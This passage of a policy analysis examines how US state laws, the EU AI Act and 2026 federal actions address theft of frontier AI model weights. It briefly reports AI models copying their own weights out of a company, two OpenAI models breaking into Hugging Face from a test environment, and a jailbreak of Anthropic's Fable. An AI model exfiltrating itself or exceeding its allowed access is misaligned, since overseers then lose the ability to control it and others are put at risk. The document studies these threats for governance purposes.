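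Rules written for today's models could soon be obsolete. The chemical guidance went out of date in an industry that changes far more slowly than AI, and the tiers in the statutory design would become outdated especially fast. If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed for a given performance by about two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. An equally capable model would then fall into the middle tier, which requires only baseline controls and a yearly audit. Mitch and colleagues would let the institute's five-member board set the thresholds, so it could lower them without a new law, but it would have to do so regularly. A threshold based on what a model can do would stay useful longer than one based on computing power.

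The burden on small firms is a sound objection to the statutory design as drafted. Its lowest tier covers general-purpose models trained with less than 10²³ operations, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Their developers would have to register, adopt baseline controls at roughly SL3 and certify their own compliance. This could be expensive for a university group or a start-up, and it would protect models that few thieves would want. Congress could avoid most of the problem by leaving out the lowest tier. Most of the remaining companies could afford to comply, unlike the small defence suppliers whose costs helped to stop CMMC.

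Foreign competition is a harder objection to dismiss. Chinese developers don't have to follow American rules, so rules that delay American research could help the country they are meant to keep out. But theft helps it too. Suppose the rules slow a company's research by 5%, or about two and a half weeks a year, and a theft would give a foreign rival six months of progress. On these invented figures, the rules are worth having if they cut the yearly chance of a theft by more than ten percentage points. SL3 would probably pass this test, because leading companies are already moving towards it and the extra delay would be small. SL5 would slow research much more, so it is easier to justify for a few exceptionally dangerous models than for everything a frontier company builds.

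## Security duties in American state laws and the European AI Act

Congress has not passed anything like the statutory regime that Mitch and colleagues drafted, in which a regulator could stop a company with poor security from training models. California, New York and Illinois have passed lighter laws, and the European Union's AI Act covers frontier models. All of these laws deal with stolen models, but they impose different duties on companies.

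A disclosure duty makes a company publish how it protects its models. A reporting duty makes it tell officials when something has gone wrong. A performance duty makes it reach a certain level of security. A restaurant might likewise have to display its hygiene policy, report food poisoning or keep its refrigerators below 5°C. Only the refrigerator rule sets a standard for how it stores food. The three states rely mainly on disclosure and reporting duties, while the EU also imposes performance duties.

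### What the states make companies publish

California acted first, when its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law has applied since January 2026. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois adopted the same two thresholds. A young company with a frontier model but little revenue is therefore exempt from most of the rules.

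A large developer has to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on ten topics. One is how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't define "unreleased", but it presumably means weights that the company has not put online for download, which would include those behind a paid chatbot. The framework doesn't have to cover how the company protects algorithmic insights. The law also sets no minimum standard for protecting weights, so a company could comply by accurately describing SL2 defences.

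Companies may black out parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what sort of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is sensible, but it means the public will probably learn least about security.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California's law requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. The difference may help New York's attorney general challenge a vague framework. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by charges on large developers, to receive reports and write further rules.

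The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and its provisions take effect in stages (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The reporting section has no start date of its own, so it should apply as soon as the act takes effect.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
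|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, on the same basis as New York |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
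| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws amount to a national standard in practice because frontier companies operate across the country, at least while federal efforts to override state AI laws fail. The reporting duty also binds frontier developers below the revenue threshold, but the penalties for breaking it apply only to large developers.

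### Theft without injury

The three states use the same definition of a reportable theft. A "critical safety incident" includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service steals a company's best model, the company therefore does not have to report the theft under this clause until someone is killed or injured, whatever the financial loss.

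Another clause covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from an incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. Theft of model weights by spies does not meet this definition. The clause might apply if an AI agent stole the weights on its own, but someone would have to show that the copying caused more than $1 billion in property damage, even though the company still had the original. The laws expressly exclude a fall in the value of the company's shares from that figure.

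The emergency rule doesn't fill the gap either. It requires a company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the theft must first qualify as a critical safety incident. Under a literal reading, a company that knew terrorists had stolen its model and expected an attack the next day would have no duty to warn anyone, though a court might read the rule more broadly.

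New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes an earlier text that required companies to report a compromise or release of model weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A theft by a foreign intelligence service would probably have met that test. The 2025 bill also included a performance duty, which required safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm and barred companies from deploying a model that would create such a risk (Willkie 2025).

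New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law drops the broader reporting rule and the ban on unsafe deployment. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

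There is a reasonable case for some reporting threshold, because if every unauthorised access counted, companies would have to report an engineer who opened the wrong folder, and officials would struggle to find the serious cases. But a rule limited to confirmed copying of weights out of the company would probably produce few reports, since few such leaks are known. Those reports would be most useful before anyone was hurt, while agencies could still warn other companies and look for signs that someone was using the copied model. New York's new office may be able to close the gap itself, because the act lets it consider additional reporting requirements. California and Illinois would probably have to amend their laws.

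### Holding companies to their own promises

The penalty clauses in the state laws come closest to a performance duty. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making a materially misleading statement about it. Suppose Larch, the imaginary company from the statutory design, writes in its framework that it keeps weights only on approved servers, and an investigator finds a copy on a laptop. The attorney general could sue even if no one had stolen the copy. Security promises that companies used to make voluntarily become enforceable once they are in the framework.

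As a side effect, careful lawyers will advise their clients to promise less. If one company promises SL4 and reaches SL3, while another promises "appropriate" measures and reaches SL2, only the first has clearly broken its promise, even though it is better protected. The laws limit this incentive a little by requiring a company to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop a commitment.

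The fines are small for companies of this size. With annual revenue of $6 billion, Larch takes in $1 million about every 90 minutes. Several violations would cost more, but the publicity from a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Illinois, at least, will require an independent audit each year. The auditor will see the unredacted framework, assess the company's internal controls and report on whether the company has substantially complied. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. Defence contractors have a record of wrongly declaring themselves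 compliant, which suggests that the change is worthwhile.

The audit is still a limited test of security. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. SB 315 requires expertise in frontier model safety but doesn't mention experience in breaking into networks, and it doesn't require a test attack. Companies can also make auditors read sensitive documents on company premises and restrict note-taking, which protects the documents but may make the work harder to check.

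### Europe's duty of "adequate" security

The AI Act imposes a vague performance duty. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the legal text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no minimum revenue for developers.

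The Act does not define "adequate". Recital 115, part of the explanatory text that introduces the law, mentions model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases. It suggests securing algorithms, servers and data sets as well as weights, a broader range of assets than the state laws cover.

A company can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025). Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta. CSET called the safety and security chapter the clearest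 account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure their models.

### The attackers named in the Code

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside attackers not working for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The Code describes the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have substantial infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

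This is almost exactly the attacker that RAND's SL3 should stop. The Code never requires SL3, and mentions RAND's report on model weights only as an example of guidance that companies can compare their measures with. An example policy by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked for security meeting "at least RAND SL3". That policy, *Safety and Security Framework*, appears to follow an earlier draft of the Code, so the Code's drafters may have kept the standard but removed the reference to SL3.

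The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, but after the NSA's warning of December 2026 a company could hardly omit them from its "expected threat actors". The Code does not specify how much effort by a state the company must withstand, so the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules, would have to decide whether SL3 is still adequate or the company needs SL4 or higher.

The Code's required measures are more concrete than anything in the state laws. A signatory keeps a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, and encrypts the weights in storage and in transit. At least every six months, it reviews who and what may use them. It also runs background checks on staff who could obtain access, and checks its training data for signs of tampering. The Code counts AI models among the possible insider threats, since a model might copy its own weights out of the company.

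Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and they can introduce protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. They have to use confidential computing only "as appropriate". A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

A signatory ordinarily sends the AI Office a report on its Security Goal, its defences and why they are sufficient before it puts a model on the market. It may redact this report only where national security law requires it to. The AI Office should therefore learn much more about a company's defences than the public learns from an American framework. The office will also hold descriptions of several companies' defences, so it needs good security itself.

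### One theft under four laws

Suppose Larch discovers on 1 February 2027 that a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights of a model it has trained but not yet released. Nobody has been harmed. Larch sells other models in Europe, has signed the Code and operates in all three states.

| Law | Must Larch report the theft now? | Could it face a penalty for weak security? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Only if it broke its framework or misled people; up to $1 million per violation |
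| New York RAISE Act | No, unless the new office has added a rule | Only if it broke its framework or misled people; up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Probably not for breaking a framework, since that duty starts in 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Under the Code, to the AI Office by 6 February | Yes, if the Act covers the model; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

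New York's act might not apply. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and Larch may have done all the work on this model elsewhere.

The European deadline comes from the Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include an "unauthorised actor" transferring weights out of secure storage. Larch would then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes a November 2025 form for reporting these incidents.

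A company that had not signed could dispute the duty to report. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists the harms that make an incident serious: death or serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of a copy that nobody has used fits this list poorly. The Commission could argue that the theft seriously harmed Larch's property, but Larch still has its weights.

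It is also unclear whether the Act's security duties cover unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, but Recital 115 calls for protection "along the entire model lifecycle". Even a signatory might therefore contest a fine for losing an unreleased model, although ignoring the five-day rule would still break its own commitment. Larch could not use this argument if the thieves had taken a model already on sale in Europe.

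With $6 billion in revenue, Larch could face a European fine of up to $180 million. That is far more than any single state penalty but less than the $300 million that proper security would cost in the earlier example. The Commission can also order a company to fix the problem or take a model off the market, so paying the fine would not entitle Larch to stay insecure.

Suppose that in June criminals use a copy of the stolen model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The state reporting duties then begin, because the theft has resulted in a death. Larch must tell California within 15 days of discovering this. It must tell Illinois, and New York if that state's law applies, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it. Larch would first have to learn that the attackers had used its model, which they have strong reasons to hide.

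### Enforcement in Europe

The security duty for model developers has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, explained that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned certain tools for making sexual images, but enforcement against model developers began on schedule. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines.

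According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. TIC's en la Web (2026) reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* that the requests went to more than thirty companies, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September it was "high time" for AI companies to get their advanced models under control. The spokesman added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

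He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, not about stolen weights. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models, running in a test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. His complaint applies equally to the theft of weights, because officials depend on companies to tell them about a break-in that no outsider has noticed.

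The Commission also has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, about one for each company that received a request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Model evaluations do not test protection against theft, so the AI Office will also need its own network specialists or reliable reports from outside testers.

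California should publish some evidence of its own, because from January 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. But because of how the law defines these incidents, the summary could omit even several thefts of frontier models if nobody was hurt.

### Does disclosure change behaviour?

In SB 53, California's lawmakers wrote that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all gave consistent and sufficient information. They did not claim that publication alone would make models secure, and added that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that without a common transparency rule, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is a good argument for making existing practice compulsory, but it doesn't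 show that companies would go beyond it. Anthropic already published a framework, so it had less to change under the law than a company that had none.

Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, objected that AI companies "grade their own homework" (quoted by Anintent). The Illinois audit answers part of this criticism, although companies will still write the standard they are audited against. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) asked whether New York's RAISE Act went far enough, and pointed out that the governor had softened the liability rules so that a company could blame others for an incident. Under those rules, a company that suffered a theft could blame the thief.

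Disclosure does help critics assess companies' security plans. Google DeepMind had published its plan, so Nevo could criticise the company for planning only SL2 for certain dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, has compared companies' frameworks with the Code's security measures, which it could not have done if the frameworks were secret. But outsiders can learn from a framework only what a company intends, not whether the weights are actually safe. Publication is therefore more likely to shame companies into matching their competitors' written policies than to get them to pay for SL5, which none of them has.

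Disclosure could even weaken the incentive to invest in security if lawmakers treated it as a substitute for liability. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. Under such a law, a company that published a weak plan and then negligently let its model be stolen might owe nothing to the people the thieves harmed with it.

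## Washington's orders and requests to AI companies in 2026

The state and European laws were drafted in public, so companies could read the requirements before they applied. In 2026 the Trump administration moved much faster, using agreements, an executive order, an export-control letter and private requests. None of these relied on a new act of Congress, and some left companies unsure what the government could make them do.

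| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | The Commerce Department announces wider testing of frontier models | Voluntary agreements |
| 2 June | The president sets up early government access to new models | Executive order that disclaims any licensing power |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | Export-control directive |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 | Government request |
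| October and November | AI companies reportedly pause cryptography research | Reported NSA request |
| December | The NSA reportedly considers lasting rules for that research | Unclear |

### Testing agreements and an executive order

CAISI and its predecessor had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements since 2024. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and that it had renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the administration's AI Action Plan. According to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), CAISI reported completing more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

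Although the tests do not measure a company's security, they may indirectly help protect companies. Agencies that learn early about a dangerous model know which company's servers foreign spies will want to break into.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which built on this arrangement but gave the main decision to the NSA. In the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the framework works as follows:

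1. Several agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
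5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Tillipman reads the second step as letting the director both set the threshold and decide whether individual models meet it. The threshold is secret, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagrees with the result cannot appeal under it.

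The order's opening section lists protecting American intellectual property from theft as a policy goal, but its operative sections put no security duty on AI companies. The framework mentions cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions on the government's access to a model, so they seem to protect the model while the government has it. The threshold also depends only on the model's abilities, so two companies with equally capable models would get the same designation even if one had reached SL4 and the other only SL2.

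The framework may create a new target for attackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that they might go after federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models. It also said the framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Three days after signing the order, the president issued the separate memorandum that offers companies the NSA's help with their own defences.

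### How a voluntary scheme can bind

Industry figures had fought hard over the word "voluntary". The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders objected. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 and stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised a compulsory licence for developing or releasing them.

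According to the legal journal Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created such a licence anyway, because the order did not rely on any statute that would support one. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless welcomed the order, and OpenAI promised early access to its covered models. Tillipman says this was partly because the companies wanted to help write the terms and partly because they wanted to sell to the government.

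She argues that an agency can turn a voluntary scheme into a condition of doing business without any new law. Suppose two AI suppliers bid for a $500 million contract and each scores 80 points for quality. The agency gives one of them five extra points for taking part in the government's testing framework, so the other loses the contract even though nobody ordered it to join. A few years later the agency can make participation a minimum requirement, and large contractors can demand it from the AI companies whose models they use.

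FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and only later became law. An agency could use the same method to require better protection of model weights, as Congress has told the Pentagon to do for military AI. The June order uses this method, if at all, to obtain access to models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

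On the evening of Friday 12 June, ten days after the president had disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to deny its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to every foreign national. This applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Both models became available again on 1 July.

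According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not specify the government's security concern. The company believed that officials were reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. An unnamed official quoted by Axios, whose account Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeated, said that the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release before issuing the order, without success. The official also said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

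Anthropic disputed the evidence. It said that in the demonstration it had reviewed, the technique exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had yet found a method that defeated them broadly. The company had an obvious interest in this account, but the government published nothing to rebut it.

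The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the letter suited this case. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the letter to foreigners from every country. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

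A more basic question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The essay considers it probably a release if a Canadian engineer at Anthropic opens the file of model weights, because she then has the technology itself, but a Canadian tourist who asks Fable for a recipe receives only text. The Commerce Department has in the past treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and has said that merely being able to access a technology does not count as a release.

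The department could reply that access to a model amounts to release, because users can copy its abilities through distillation. The essay counters with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay concludes that the letter's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

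The department would have had a stronger legal basis if it had used export law to prevent theft. If access to model weights required a licence, officials could decide which foreign employees may handle them and set conditions on how the company stores them. A Biden administration rule would have created a control category covering model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

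The withdrawal probably did little to improve Anthropic's security. It added no protection for the weights, which a thief could still have taken from the company's servers. Customers could not distil the two models for 19 days, but Moonshot AI still distilled Fable 5, according to the September advisory. The letter also excluded foreign employees whether or not they posed a risk, which is a crude substitute for vetting. The withdrawal may have hurt defence elsewhere, since customers who were using the models to find flaws in their own software suddenly lost access.

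### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, without being ordered to, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but was acting at the government's request. OpenAI did not believe such a process should become the long-term default, according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

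The request had no published legal basis, but OpenAI could accept it without one because a company may always delay its own product. However, OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two models for all users. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats that loss as an implicit threat to every later release. The centre is a progressive think tank that often criticises the president, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took a similar view. It argued on the day of OpenAI's announcement that a supposedly voluntary programme had become involuntary preapproval.

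A limited release can make a model slightly harder to copy, because fewer accounts can be used to distil it and the company knows who holds them. There is no public evidence that the government asked for better protection of the weights before it approved the wider launch.

A conventional licence has published criteria, a decision deadline and some way to appeal, but OpenAI could not know in advance how long it would wait. The administration reportedly finished the framework under the June order in early August but did not publish it. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which can test models only if companies are free to give it access. Conner also wrote the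 Center for American Progress article, so the two sources represent one opinion.

The public record may leave out measures that improved protection. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy. Officials also told CAISI, a week after the June order, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. Outsiders therefore know more about which models the government delayed than about what its tests found.

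### A request to stop breaking codes

The second episode concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on problems whose solutions could help break encryption. They had been discussing this since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

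The next day, a Reuters report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei had found it unclear whether all three did. Much of the story still relies on anonymous sources.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Researchers at two companies independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet | OpenAI and Anthropic, in a joint statement |
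| The companies believe they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | No named source, in VandeHei |
| The NSA asked three companies to pause | Two anonymous sources, in Geo News; the NSA has not said whether it did |
| Google's cryptography research almost stopped in November | The same two sources |
| Anthropic's had been on hold since October | One of the two |
| Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work | No named source, in VandeHei |
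| The NSA is considering security clearances and first access to findings | Two anonymous sources, in Geo News |

In their joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were limiting customers' use of their models to find such weaknesses. On a podcast the next day, Altman said the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research, which he called a "huge national security issue". His remark is consistent with the reports of a request but does not confirm them.

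The NSA disputed these reports in a statement on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* by Barrett (2026), but DiMolfetta noted that it did not say whether it had made the request. The agency could have asked for a pause in one branch of mathematics and still sincerely believed that it was not slowing AI, since most of the companies' work has nothing to do with encryption.

### Can a pause protect research from theft?

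Officials reportedly asked for the pause because they worried that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress against encryption. A pause helps with this because China cannot steal results that the companies have not produced. It also works immediately, whereas reaching SL5 would take years. An official who thought the companies could not keep out a Chinese intelligence service that winter had few other quick options.

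It does not protect results that already exist, though. By December the companies had findings on file, and their researchers knew them. The companies restricted access to these findings, which is the clearest protective step in either episode. The NSA may have asked them to, or they may have thought of it themselves.

A pause also does not stop a rival from finding the same weaknesses independently. OpenAI and Anthropic had each discovered weaknesses on their own, so a capable laboratory elsewhere might too. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working while Americans stopped for 60 days, the lead would shrink to 30 days. That assumes the gap in cryptography is the same as the general gap between models, which is far from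 certain. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the whole effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

The pause therefore makes most sense as a short measure, while thieves are likely to be faster than foreign researchers. Each week should be put to use, for example by banks and software makers to change their encryption or by the companies to secure their findings. The NSA used some of the time to prepare a public warning and guidance on moving to newer encryption. The warning and guidance would not make an AI company harder to rob, but they reduce the damage a thief could do with the findings.

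### Clearances, first access and limits on customers

The rules the NSA is reportedly considering would last longer than a pause, and some would protect against theft better than others.

Security clearances for sensitive cryptography work come closest to real protection, and RAND's scale for algorithmic insights includes them at its top level. But AI companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign specialists or limit key research to American staff. One of the anonymous sources said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer read it. They would still remember it, and a foreign employer might try to hire them.

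Under a first-access rule, the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result before others did. This would help the agency warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but it would not stop thieves from breaking into the company, and it would put the result in one more place that someone could attack. A company might also worry that the agency would keep a useful weakness secret.

The proposed limits on commercial users are aimed at customers who misuse a model and would offer no protection once its weights were stolen.

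Geo News did not report how the government would impose the proposals, and Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for private employees who work on its own sensitive projects, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has historically controlled exports of cryptography. In the 1990s the government tried to limit the use and export of many advanced encryption programs, but eventually failed.

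Large companies and independent experts have argued that controls on AI encryption research would themselves harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). The companies have money at stake, but their argument has some merit because defenders need to know which algorithms are weak to replace them, and American AI companies are unusually well placed to find out.

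### The case for acting quickly and quietly

The most obvious advantage of informal action is speed. The Commerce Department stopped two models in one evening, while the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification took years to reach its first contracts. If a company were about to release a model that could shut down hospitals, a process that began with a consultation paper would be too slow to prevent the release.

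Secrecy can also be justified. An announcement in the summer that three named companies were close to breaking encryption would have shown every intelligence service where to look and what to steal, and might have caused panic before anyone could offer advice. VandeHei called the handling of the episode "smart, proactive thinking" and wrote that all three companies saw the NSA's guidance as good news.

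Officials can correct an informal decision quickly. Anthropic's models returned after 19 days, and OpenAI got its wider launch after 12. A statutory threshold written in June might have been wrong by December, and Congress would then have had to amend it.

These advantages are greatest in the first days of an emergency, before anyone has had time to write rules, and much weaker for the fifth or tenth intervention of the same kind. VandeHei, who gave no names, said the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and he compared this to a secret regulatory regime. By then officials had enough experience to state some general criteria.

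### Arbitrary decisions and missing courts

Without criteria, nobody can tell whether the government treats companies alike. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on the market, had the same capabilities that the Fable jailbreak revealed. There may have been a good reason for the difference, such as evidence officials had not shared. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt practically all new releases, since no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

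Tillipman accepts that the test questions have to stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But she objects to secrecy about the reasons for a designation and about the standard itself, including what the tests cover and what score a model needs. She proposes that CAISI publish a common method and let accredited outside testers use it, with the NSA supplying classified threat information in a confidential annex.

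A court could have tested the June letter because it was a legal order. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to the models was protected informational material. The models returned eight days later. A request is much harder to challenge in court. OpenAI's customers lost twelve days of access to GPT-5.6, but there was no government order to contest and OpenAI had agreed to the delay. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, so the need for secrecy does not by itself justify leaving companies without a hearing.

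Another risk is that officials will use these powers for other purposes. The best evidence is the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. In February 2026, the department moved to stop doing business with Anthropic and to make its own suppliers do the same. It called the company a "supply chain risk", and the government ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures.

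*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who said in April that the NSA, part of the same department, was using Anthropic's most powerful model. The agency may have isolated the model well enough to use it safely, but it still seems unlikely that the label reflected only a judgement about danger. The department appears to have used a security finding to gain leverage in a commercial dispute.

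This history affected how people read the June letter. Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether the government had acted out of concern for safety or to hurt a company it disliked. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also worried about later administrations, since officials who can block a company's revenue can ask for concessions unrelated to security. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute.

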